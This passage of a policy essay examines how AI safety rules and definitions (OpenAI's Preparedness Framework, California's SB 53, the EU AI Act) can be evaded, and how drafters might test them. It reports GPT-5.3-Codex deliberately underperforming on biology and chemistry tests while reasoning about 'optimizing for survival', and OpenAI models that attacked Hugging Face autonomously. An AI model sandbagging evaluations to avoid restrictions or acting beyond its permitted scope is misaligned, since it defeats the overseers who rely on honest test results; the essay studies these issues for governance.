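A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases, its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

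That is a problem for OpenAI's decision rule, which relies on low scores to rule a level out. OpenAI considers doing well on all three kinds of hacking test "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any of them isn't High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI treated the model as High because it "cannot rule out" that level. Given the same scores, a developer that waited for proof could have released the model without the extra safeguards.

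### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), a more definite claim than the system card made. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of hacking, and required some users to verify their identity. These safeguards mainly targeted misuse by customers.

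The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

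OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model required these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

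The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework's table, but in the column on risks. That column describes two dangers from a High model: people could carry out more cyberattacks, and a model that also has long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own controls. The next column, on safeguards, includes an entry to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. That entry doesn't mention autonomy.

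OpenAI's reading has some support. Under the framework, staff are to choose safeguards by working out how the associated risk could come about, and the second danger arises only if the model is autonomous. A separate table suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. Listing both conditions would be partly redundant if a High cyber model always needed the safeguards. The critic who reviewed the framework had noticed the problem before OpenAI did, writing in a footnote that it was "not clear" whether the safeguards depended on autonomy.

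The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though. Other entries in the same list have conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could have added one about autonomy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that a developer can cite a model's lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, in a report that the Safety Advisory Group reviews, but can't use it as a reason to skip the requirement. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, wouldn't be adequate for such a report.

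Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The critic's footnote still gives reason to doubt that the meaning was obvious, since the critic had no motive to excuse OpenAI.

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The system card also contains some evidence that the model had this autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, though it isn't clear how much human direction the model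 had.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy properly. The framework doesn't expressly forbid this inconsistency, but assuming that the model had both capabilities would probably have triggered the safeguards.

### What happened next

California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described changes to the framework as still to come.

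By then, the argument about autonomy was harder to make for newer models. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack and criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

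The attack also raised the question of whether those models had reached Critical. A model can reach it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston thought this might require a more severe flaw than the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets", given only a general goal. The July attack fits this criterion better, but somebody would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard.

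On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Astra having met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold and was the first model it had designated Critical.

Under the framework, once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But smaller training runs continued after 7 August, including some work on Astra. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" didn't yet trigger the halt, or that its new rules on isolation and monitoring were the safeguards it had to specify. A critic could reply that the framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards against which to check those rules.

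### When a company's promise becomes law

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a misplaced condition in a company's table can raise a legal question.

The Midas Project's legal claim also depends on which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. In a report at the time, Nolan treated the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as binding in California. In the replies Nolan quoted, OpenAI disputed the commitments' meaning but not their legal status. In July, Nolan described the same framework as voluntary.

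Between the two articles, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under California law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical descriptions for cybersecurity almost word for word, as Tiers 2 and 3, but doesn't require misalignment safeguards at either tier. It covers loss of control separately, in tiers that are mostly "exploratory", where OpenAI commits to safety measures "as appropriate". The February complaint would be much harder to make under this text. The new framework also had to satisfy the EU's code of practice, so this doesn't show that OpenAI wrote it to avoid such complaints.

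Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards.

The law seems to reward vague promises, as it does with the criteria for a "substantially modified" model. In August 2025, xAI made an unusually exact promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the problem because xAI had named a test and a number.

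A developer can also change its framework. Johnston said SB 53 requires little more than adopting a plan of your choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to the list of safeguards the day before the release and published its reasons, the Midas Project would have had little basis for a legal complaint. Even this weak duty to disclose changes has some value, because it makes a company announce when it weakens a promise.

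The stricter a company's promises about models that cross a threshold, the more reason it has to find that its own model falls short. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI also exposed itself to the February complaint partly by being cautious. If it had insisted on proof before treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the dispute over safeguards wouldn't have arisen. Penalising companies in that position could discourage them from erring on the side of caution when they are unsure what a model can do.

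The best argument for company-written rules is that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher attributes this view to the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a possible strength. The history of the tests supports Ball. If a legislature had written ExploitBench into a statute, it would have needed a new test as soon as Astra got full marks. Developers also know their models best and can revise a threshold without waiting for a vote.

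Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think companies should either. In American accounting, a private board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the companies that benefit from vague standards would no longer write them, though the board would still depend on those companies for much of its information about what their models can do.

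## Which ways of drafting hold up against hostile reading?

No way of drafting a definition stops every evasion. The methods that leave the fewest gaps also tend to give officials the most discretion, which worries honest developers as well as evasive ones. Drafters have to decide which evasions matter most and how much uncertainty is worth accepting to stop them.

### Defining a model by what it can do

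If a rule names a technique, a developer can avoid the rule by switching to another technique. New York's 2025 clause on distillation would not have covered a developer that got similar abilities by merging two published models. A definition based on abilities covers both methods.

President Biden's 2023 order had a definition of this kind alongside its better-known compute threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition applied regardless of safeguards, so training a model to refuse wouldn't have exempted it. But a covered model also needed "at least tens of billions of parameters", so the developer of a small distilled model could have relied on its size to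 avoid the definition, however dangerous the model was.

British drug law tested this method earlier. Chemists kept altering banned molecules slightly to make legal substitutes, so Parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which covers anything that can have a psychoactive effect on a person who consumes it but exempts alcohol, caffeine, medicines and some other products. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling the substitutes, though some of the trade had moved to street dealers. Defendants accused of supplying nitrous oxide argued that it was an exempt medicine, and some early prosecutions collapsed, but the Court of Appeal later rejected the argument. A similarly broad definition of a dangerous model would probably also lead developers to argue about the exemptions, in this case for research and evaluation, instead of the definition.

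The main drawback is that abilities are hard to measure, especially before training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if dangerous abilities trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them.

Definitions based on effects can also cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill on AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs and services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that merely used AI, but the example still works for a mid-sized company.

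### Several triggers joined by "or"

A developer can escape a definition by avoiding just one of its conditions if they are joined with "and", but must avoid all of them if they are joined with "or".

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose model to count as having systemic risk. Either technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that the first condition holds. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still classify the model as having systemic risk.

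The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 also used "or", to catch efficient models below its compute threshold. It covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to match the performance of one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have covered many distilled models, but the comparison was badly chosen. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Developers could therefore have kept disputing how well a model that nobody had trained would have scored.

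Alternative triggers also tend to cover more models over time. As methods improve, a cheap model will eventually match the best models of 2024, and a start-up that builds one would have the duties of a frontier developer. The start-up would also have to keep checking every trigger, whereas a single numerical threshold lets most companies see at once that a law doesn't apply to them.

### A number the developer can argue against

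A threshold can also shift the burden of proof to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risks.

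Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with other evidence about its capabilities. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations should therefore have a better chance of leaving the class than one at 10^26.

The presumption stops a developer from benefiting by withholding its test results. If the Commission had to prove that each model was dangerous, it would depend on evidence held mostly by the developer. The presumption also makes a low threshold more tolerable, because the developer of a harmless model can rebut it.

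But the developer still chooses most of the evidence, and a model that deliberately does badly on tests would help its developer's case. Below the threshold, the burden of proof falls on the Commission instead, which gives developers more reason to use the 30% error allowed in compute estimates to stay below it. The procedure is also expensive, because the Commission needs staff who can assess technical arguments and a developer with a harmless model has to prove that it is not dangerous.

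### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a fact about the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research. They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability, since OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. Some risks, such as a spy stealing an algorithm or an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems, also don't come from any one model.

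They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Under a compute rule, somebody has to decide whether the second model inherits the first one's status. That decision is unnecessary if the law covers the company.

Their illustrative clause covers any developer whose budget for building broadly capable AI exceeded $1 billion last year or is due to exceed it this year. The law could require the company to regularly disclose major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying. This would make several disputes over wording much less important. Google would have had to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro whether or not an "experimental" version counted as deployed, and a company couldn't avoid disclosure by keeping a powerful teacher model in-house and selling only the student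 model.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches by using training compute to decide who is a frontier developer and then imposing heavier duties on large ones. SB 53 defines a developer as large if its revenue was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act requires both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months.

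The table applies these tests to three companies whose figures have been steady for three years. The first two have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI | Not large | Not large | Covered |
| AI company with $300 million in annual revenue that spends $600 million a year on AI | Not large | Large | Not covered |
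| Retailer with $20 billion in annual revenue that spends $5 million a year fine-tuning someone else's frontier model | Large, if it is a frontier developer at all | Not large | Not covered |

A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition is much lower than California's, but the drafters joined it to the spending test with "and", so the laboratory still avoids the heavier duties. It would have to file only the transparency and incident reports required of every frontier developer. The spending test sensibly excludes a retailer whose revenue is a poor measure of its AI work.

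Timing can matter as much as the amount. If a company's revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, SB 53 won't treat it as large until January 2028. Under the US House text of the FRONTIER Act, officials would apply the test on the first day of every month. They would also count spending "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so a developer couldn't shrink its total by reclassifying the cost of a data centre. But a developer that gave a cloud company shares in exchange for computing time might still argue that it hadn't "paid or incurred" anything.

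The obvious evasion is to split the spending between several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company they use as a shell, labour law can treat closely connected firms as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such schemes to be easy to spot, since so few companies are at the frontier.

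That is probably right about crude schemes, but the affiliate clause still needs careful wording. California's clause covers direct and indirect control. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that, through an intermediary, controls another, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that a laboratory owns directly, so the laboratory could move half of its spending there. A court would probably reject that reading as absurd, but adding "directly or" would remove the argument. Even a well-drafted clause might not cover a joint venture among three equal partners, none of which controls it.

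Company triggers burden small firms less than most of the alternatives do. This is also their main weakness, because someone who distils a dangerous model for $8 million would be far below every threshold in the table. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

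### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have faced hostile readers for much longer than AI regulators have. Evelyn Gregory created a company, used it to transfer shares to herself, and dissolved it within days. These steps fitted the statute's description of a corporate reorganisation, which would have lowered her tax. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court disregarded them because the company had no business purpose.

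Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine, which grew out of cases like this, into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. The penalty applies even if the taxpayer acted in good faith, and is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

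The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, from 2013, is narrower. It applies to tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", taking account of the purpose of the tax rules. The repetition is deliberate, because the taxpayer should win if reasonable people could disagree about whether an arrangement was reasonable. The tax authority, HMRC, has the burden of proof and must consult an independent panel before applying the rule.

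An AI law could similarly disregard any step in developing a model that a company took mainly to escape the law. This would cover two companies that split a modification to stay below the EU's one-third threshold, and a developer that posted its own synthetic data online to avoid counting the compute used to make it. SB 1047 had a more limited version, under which courts could disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". That protected the state's ability to collect penalties and damages, but didn't change which models the bill covered.

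Such a clause wouldn't cover choices that also make commercial sense. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and shift compute from training to answering because the answers improve. Either choice can take a model below a threshold, but a regulator would struggle to show that avoiding the law was the main purpose. The regulator would need internal memos or witnesses to prove it, and well-advised companies would be careful about what they wrote down.

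There is little evidence on whether these tax rules changed behaviour. HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to avoidance fell during the 2010s. But Parliament also began making users of many avoidance schemes pay disputed tax in advance, and later penalised the advisers who enabled failed schemes, so it's hard to say how much the general rule contributed. The independent panel didn't publish its first opinion until 2017, when it rejected a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion. Until 2022, tax examiners in the United States needed a senior executive's approval to invoke the codified doctrine. Rare use could mean that the rules deterred avoidance or that officials were reluctant to apply them.

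An AI regulator would also start without the decades of case law that tax authorities can draw on. An anti-avoidance clause therefore seems more useful as a backup to a fairly clear definition than as a replacement for one.

### Who may change the definition

Even a good threshold goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI compares putting a definition in a statute with putting it in agency regulations. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is more likely to survive a legal challenge, but legislatures are slow to amend it. An agency can use more technical expertise and update its regulations sooner, but it usually needs authority from a statute. The institute suggests that Congress can combine the two approaches by setting a basic definition and letting an agency add the details.

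The four main texts divide this power differently.

| Law or bill | Power to change the threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can amend it, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | Only the legislature can change it, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York's RAISE Act | The regulator can make rules, but probably can't replace the number in the statute |
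| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official could raise it but not lower it |

A power to update a definition is of little use if officials can't agree on a replacement. In the EU, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the technology, but it largely decides for itself when an amendment is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

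The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of the attorney general's proposed rulemaking power among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Removing the power limits officials' discretion, but a developer that finds a gap can keep using it until the legislature acts. The technology department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

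DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that New York's regulator can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the law. It could define "substantially modified" or list the kinds of internal use that count as extensive. But a regulation generally can't override a statute, so the regulator probably couldn't lower the compute threshold to cover distilled models.

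The FRONTIER Act's instructions for updating thresholds are in tension. The official would have to choose the thresholds that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for more efficient algorithms. But greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the bill wouldn't allow. If the same abilities took a third as much compute each year, then after three years, about 4 × 10^24 operations would train a model equivalent to one that had taken 10^26.

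A power only to raise the threshold protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. It also makes sense if the law is meant only for the very largest models, which will probably stay above 10^26. But Congress would have to amend the act to cover a dangerous model below the threshold, and it may be slow to do so. By mid-September 2026, no AI bill approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

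Changing a threshold may not be enough if the measure behind it becomes obsolete. In the 1990s, the United States controlled exports of supercomputers according to how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. The Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. The institute recounts that the measure eventually became obsolete and that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. An AI regulator may need the power to stop using training compute as a measure.

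American courts could make that difficult. Until 2024, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, and courts now decide for themselves which interpretation is best. The institute gives the example of a dispute over whether motors of one to three horsepower were "small electric motors". In 2011 a court deferred to the Department of Energy, which said they were. Today the court would compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the one more faithful to the statute.

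A drafter can reduce this risk by expressly authorising the agency to define "frontier model" and to use measures other than training compute. But if the power is very broad and the economic stakes are high, a court may still demand a clearer statement from Congress. The institute imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a test of abilities because a new kind of system needs little compute. Opponents could argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a large expansion.

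### Guidance and advance rulings

Official guidance can close a gap without changing the law. Suppose a developer stores a large model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run, then claims that the result is a new model made with almost no compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the Commission's guidelines as also counting the compute used to train the original. It interprets them as doing the same for distilled models, which are trained on the answers of another model, the teacher. This answers much of the argument that developers need to count only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a developer could still make that argument in court.

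Guidance works best when it explains the reasons for its examples. Otherwise a hostile reader will treat the examples as a complete list and design something just outside it. Guidance can't do much where the legislature left the main question open. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. That flexibility helps the Commission respond to new models but makes its next decision harder to predict.

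An advance ruling answers one company's question before it acts. The US Internal Revenue Service issues private letter rulings, which generally bind it in dealing with the taxpayer that asked, if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. An AI developer could use a similar procedure to ask, before launch, whether giving a model to 5,000 volunteers would count as "deploying" it in California. A company that chose not to ask would find it harder to claim later that it had been confused about the rule.

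A developer can still describe its plans selectively, so the ruling should lapse if the facts change. Small companies may not be able to afford the lawyers, and secret rulings would give an advantage to companies that can. Publishing each ruling without the company's name would reduce that advantage, though readers might easily guess which developer had asked about a very large model.

Rulings also help only if officials stand by them. The Commerce Department had published opinions that remote use of software wasn't an export, but it still ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A statute could require an agency to withdraw an opinion publicly, and give companies time to adjust, before penalising anyone who had relied on it.

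### Settling disputes over company policies

A company that writes its own policy can state how it wants people to read it. If OpenAI had written in its framework that a High cybersecurity model needed safeguards against misalignment only when it also had long-range autonomy, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been about the evidence for autonomy.

The policy could state the purpose of each threshold and give examples on both sides of it. It could also include a rule for cases nobody foresaw, such as "If two readings are reasonable, we will follow the stricter one until the outside reviewer decides." Similarly, courts sometimes interpret unclear contracts against the party that wrote them, because that party could have been clearer. However, under this rule a badly worded sentence might delay a safe model for weeks.

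The outside reviewer matters because a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own promises. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, makes binding decisions about individual posts but only recommends changes to Meta's policies. An AI company could similarly let a panel decide what a threshold means while keeping the power to change the threshold for future models. The company shouldn't be able to make that change during a dispute.

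The FRONTIER Act would set a weaker requirement for large developers, under which an independent auditor would report every year on whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and describe any material deviations. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and the audit might come months after a disputed release. An auditor would also struggle to show that a developer had broken a promise to take measures "as appropriate", because almost anything would comply.

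### Fair notice, discretion and strict courts

The strongest legal objection to broad drafting is that people must be able to find out what a law requires before a government punishes them. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that a law is too vague if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". According to DWT, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related complaint that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

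The vagueness objection has more force against some AI rules than others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law, partly because businesses can often ask the regulator what a rule means. A broad definition is therefore easier to defend if it triggers a duty to publish a report, and if developers can get an advance ruling. It would be much harder to defend in the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines an uncertain definition of superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

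A drafter can give honest developers some protection and still keep the broad definition. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act excuse certain false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A law could treat a mistaken reading of a definition the same way if the developer had told the regulator about that reading in advance. Once the regulator rejected the reading, the developer would have to comply, but it wouldn't owe a penalty for having followed the reading until then. Evasive companies could also avoid a penalty once, but only if they had disclosed their reading.

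Officials can abuse broad definitions too. The export order against Anthropic is a warning, since it gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a doubtful reading of the law. The British tax rule limits this danger by putting the burden of proof on the authority and involving an independent panel. Under the FRONTIER Act, a change to a threshold would apply only to future duties and take effect at least 180 days after publication. These limits suit reporting rules, but 180 days would be far too long if a developer were about to publish dangerous weights. Emergency powers probably need to be separate, with short time limits and quick access to a court.

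A court may read even a deliberately broad term narrowly. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), prosecutors charged a fisherman who had ordered his crew to throw undersized fish overboard, using a law against destroying any "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A fish is plainly a tangible object, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that in this law the phrase covered only objects used to record or preserve information. Congress had passed the law after a scandal over shredded financial documents.

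A legislature that wants "modification" to include distillation, merging and the removal of safeguards would do better to name them and say that the list isn't complete. Naming them prevents the most likely arguments about what the word covers, and leaving the list open gives a regulator some chance of applying the rule to new techniques.

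## How can a definition be tested before it takes effect?

At the beginning of 2026, Estonians discovered that their online casinos owed no tax for the year. Parliament had amended the gambling tax law with a clause that set a 5.5% rate for "skill games" but left out games of chance. SoloAzar's *Estonia faces revenue loss after tax law error leaves online casinos untaxed* quotes finance committee chair Annely Akkermann as saying that ministry lawyers, committee staff and members of parliament had all read the bill and "no one noticed". Parliament corrected the law in February, according to SBC News (2026).

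Apparently nobody had applied the clause to a particular casino. Asking how much tax an online roulette site would owe in March 2026 would probably have exposed the mistake. Drafters can test definitions in AI safety rules the same way, although the gaps are usually less obvious.

### A worked example

The table applies this invented clause to eight cases: "No developer shall release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without publishing a safety report." Unless otherwise stated, training the model took 2 × 10^26 operations.

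| Case | Result | Word that causes the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A developer opens a free "experimental" preview to everyone | Disputed | "Release": the developer may say the real launch comes later |
| A developer's engineers use the model in-house for a year | Not covered | "Release": no outsider has access |
| A developer sells access through an API and keeps the weights | Disputed | "Release": it could mean only publishing weights |
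| A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it slightly and publishes the result | Disputed | "Developer": the company did almost none of the training |
| A developer sells a student that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and learned from a teacher above the threshold | Not covered | "Trained": it leaves out the teacher's training |
| A thief posts the weights of an unreleased model online | Not covered | "Release": the developer hasn't released anything |
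| A firm adds a browser and hacking tools to a model it reaches through an API, then sells the product | Disputed | "Developer": the firm developed the product but not the model |
| One company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 6 × 10^25 and sells it | Disputed | "Trained": it's unclear whose training counts |

The clause doesn't clearly cover any of the eight. It would clearly cover a developer that trained a model from scratch and published the finished weights, which is probably the case a drafter would have in mind.

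Before changing the wording, the drafter has to decide which cases the rule should cover. Suppose the answer is all of them except the theft, which a separate rule on security would handle better. A second draft, which names the doubtful cases and leaves the list open, might read:

> A developer must publish a safety report before it uses a covered model in its own work or gives anyone outside the company access to one by any means, including a preview, an API or a download. A model is covered if training it and every model it derives from or learned from took more than 10^26 operations in total, whoever did the training. A developer is anyone who trains a model, modifies it or adds tools to it.

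This gives the intended answer in all eight cases. But it also covers some cases that the drafter would want to leave out.

| New case | Why the second draft covers it |
|---|---|
| A florist connects a chatbot to its stock list | The florist has added a tool, so it is a developer |
| A student trains a tiny spelling checker on a chatbot's answers | The chatbot's training counts towards the total |
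| A developer gives a model to outside evaluators before launch | The evaluators are outside the company |
| A developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities | Testing is arguably part of the developer's "own work" |

The most serious problem is with testing, because the developer would have to publish its safety report before running the tests the report is supposed to describe.

A third draft could exempt testing and drop the words about adding tools. This would exempt the florist, but also the firm that sells a hacking product. To exempt the spelling checker, the drafter might require a minimum cost, as New York did in 2025, or count a teacher model's training only if the teacher's answers made up more than 1% of the student model's training material. The 1% limit would exempt a student that learned a lot from relatively few answers, while a much lower limit might cover ordinary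 models trained on recent web pages.

The drafter eventually has to choose which mistakes to accept. The drafter also has to test every new draft against all the old cases, because a change that fixes one case may make the definition get another wrong.

### Cases, readers and agreement

The drafter should write the test cases before the clause and record the intended answer to each. Otherwise, the drafter will tend to think of cases that suit the wording. The list should include harmless activities, such as the florist's, because the broadest possible definition would pass a test made up only of attempts to evade the rule.

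People who didn't help write the clause should then classify the cases without seeing the intended answers or talking to each other. For an AI rule, they should include engineers, regulators and lawyers who advise developers. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking each reader whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether the rule prohibits it. A reader who answers no to both thinks the rule doesn't address the case, which a single question wouldn't show.

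Dong and colleagues give each reader's pair of answers a value of 1 if the answers imply that the rule permits the conduct, 0 if they imply that it prohibits the conduct and 0.5 if they don't settle the matter. If the average across readers is *x*, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which runs from 0 to 1. For example, if 27 of 30 readers think the clause permits an unreported preview and three think it prohibits one, *x* is 0.9 and the disagreement is 0.36. The disagreement is 1 if readers split evenly or if every reader finds the case undecidable. The rule's overall score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

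Dong and colleagues tested 20 alternative university policies about speech on harm or violence, which they had written to range from platitudes to something close to the legal test for incitement. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. Each person judged two policies and received $6, so the experiment needed about 300 people and $1,800 in payments. Using lawyers as readers would cost far more, but testing a single clause would take far fewer readers.

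A drafter can use the scores to choose between two versions of a clause tested on the same cases, but not to certify that either is clear, because scores from different sets of cases aren't comparable. Readers can also agree on a meaning the drafter didn't intend. In the worked example, nearly everyone would agree that the first draft doesn't cover internal use, which gives a low disagreement score and the wrong result. The drafter therefore also has to compare the readers' answers with the intended ones.

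There is some evidence that unclear wording predicts real disputes. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* describes a 10-point checklist, developed with Claude, for the rules of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Dong and colleagues report that the checklist predicted which contracts ended in dispute with an AUC of about 0.75, meaning that its scores would correctly pick out the disputed contract from a pair, one disputed and one not, about three times in four. Prediction markets produce enough disputes to test such a checklist, but AI safety laws have so far produced very few.

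### A team that argues for escape

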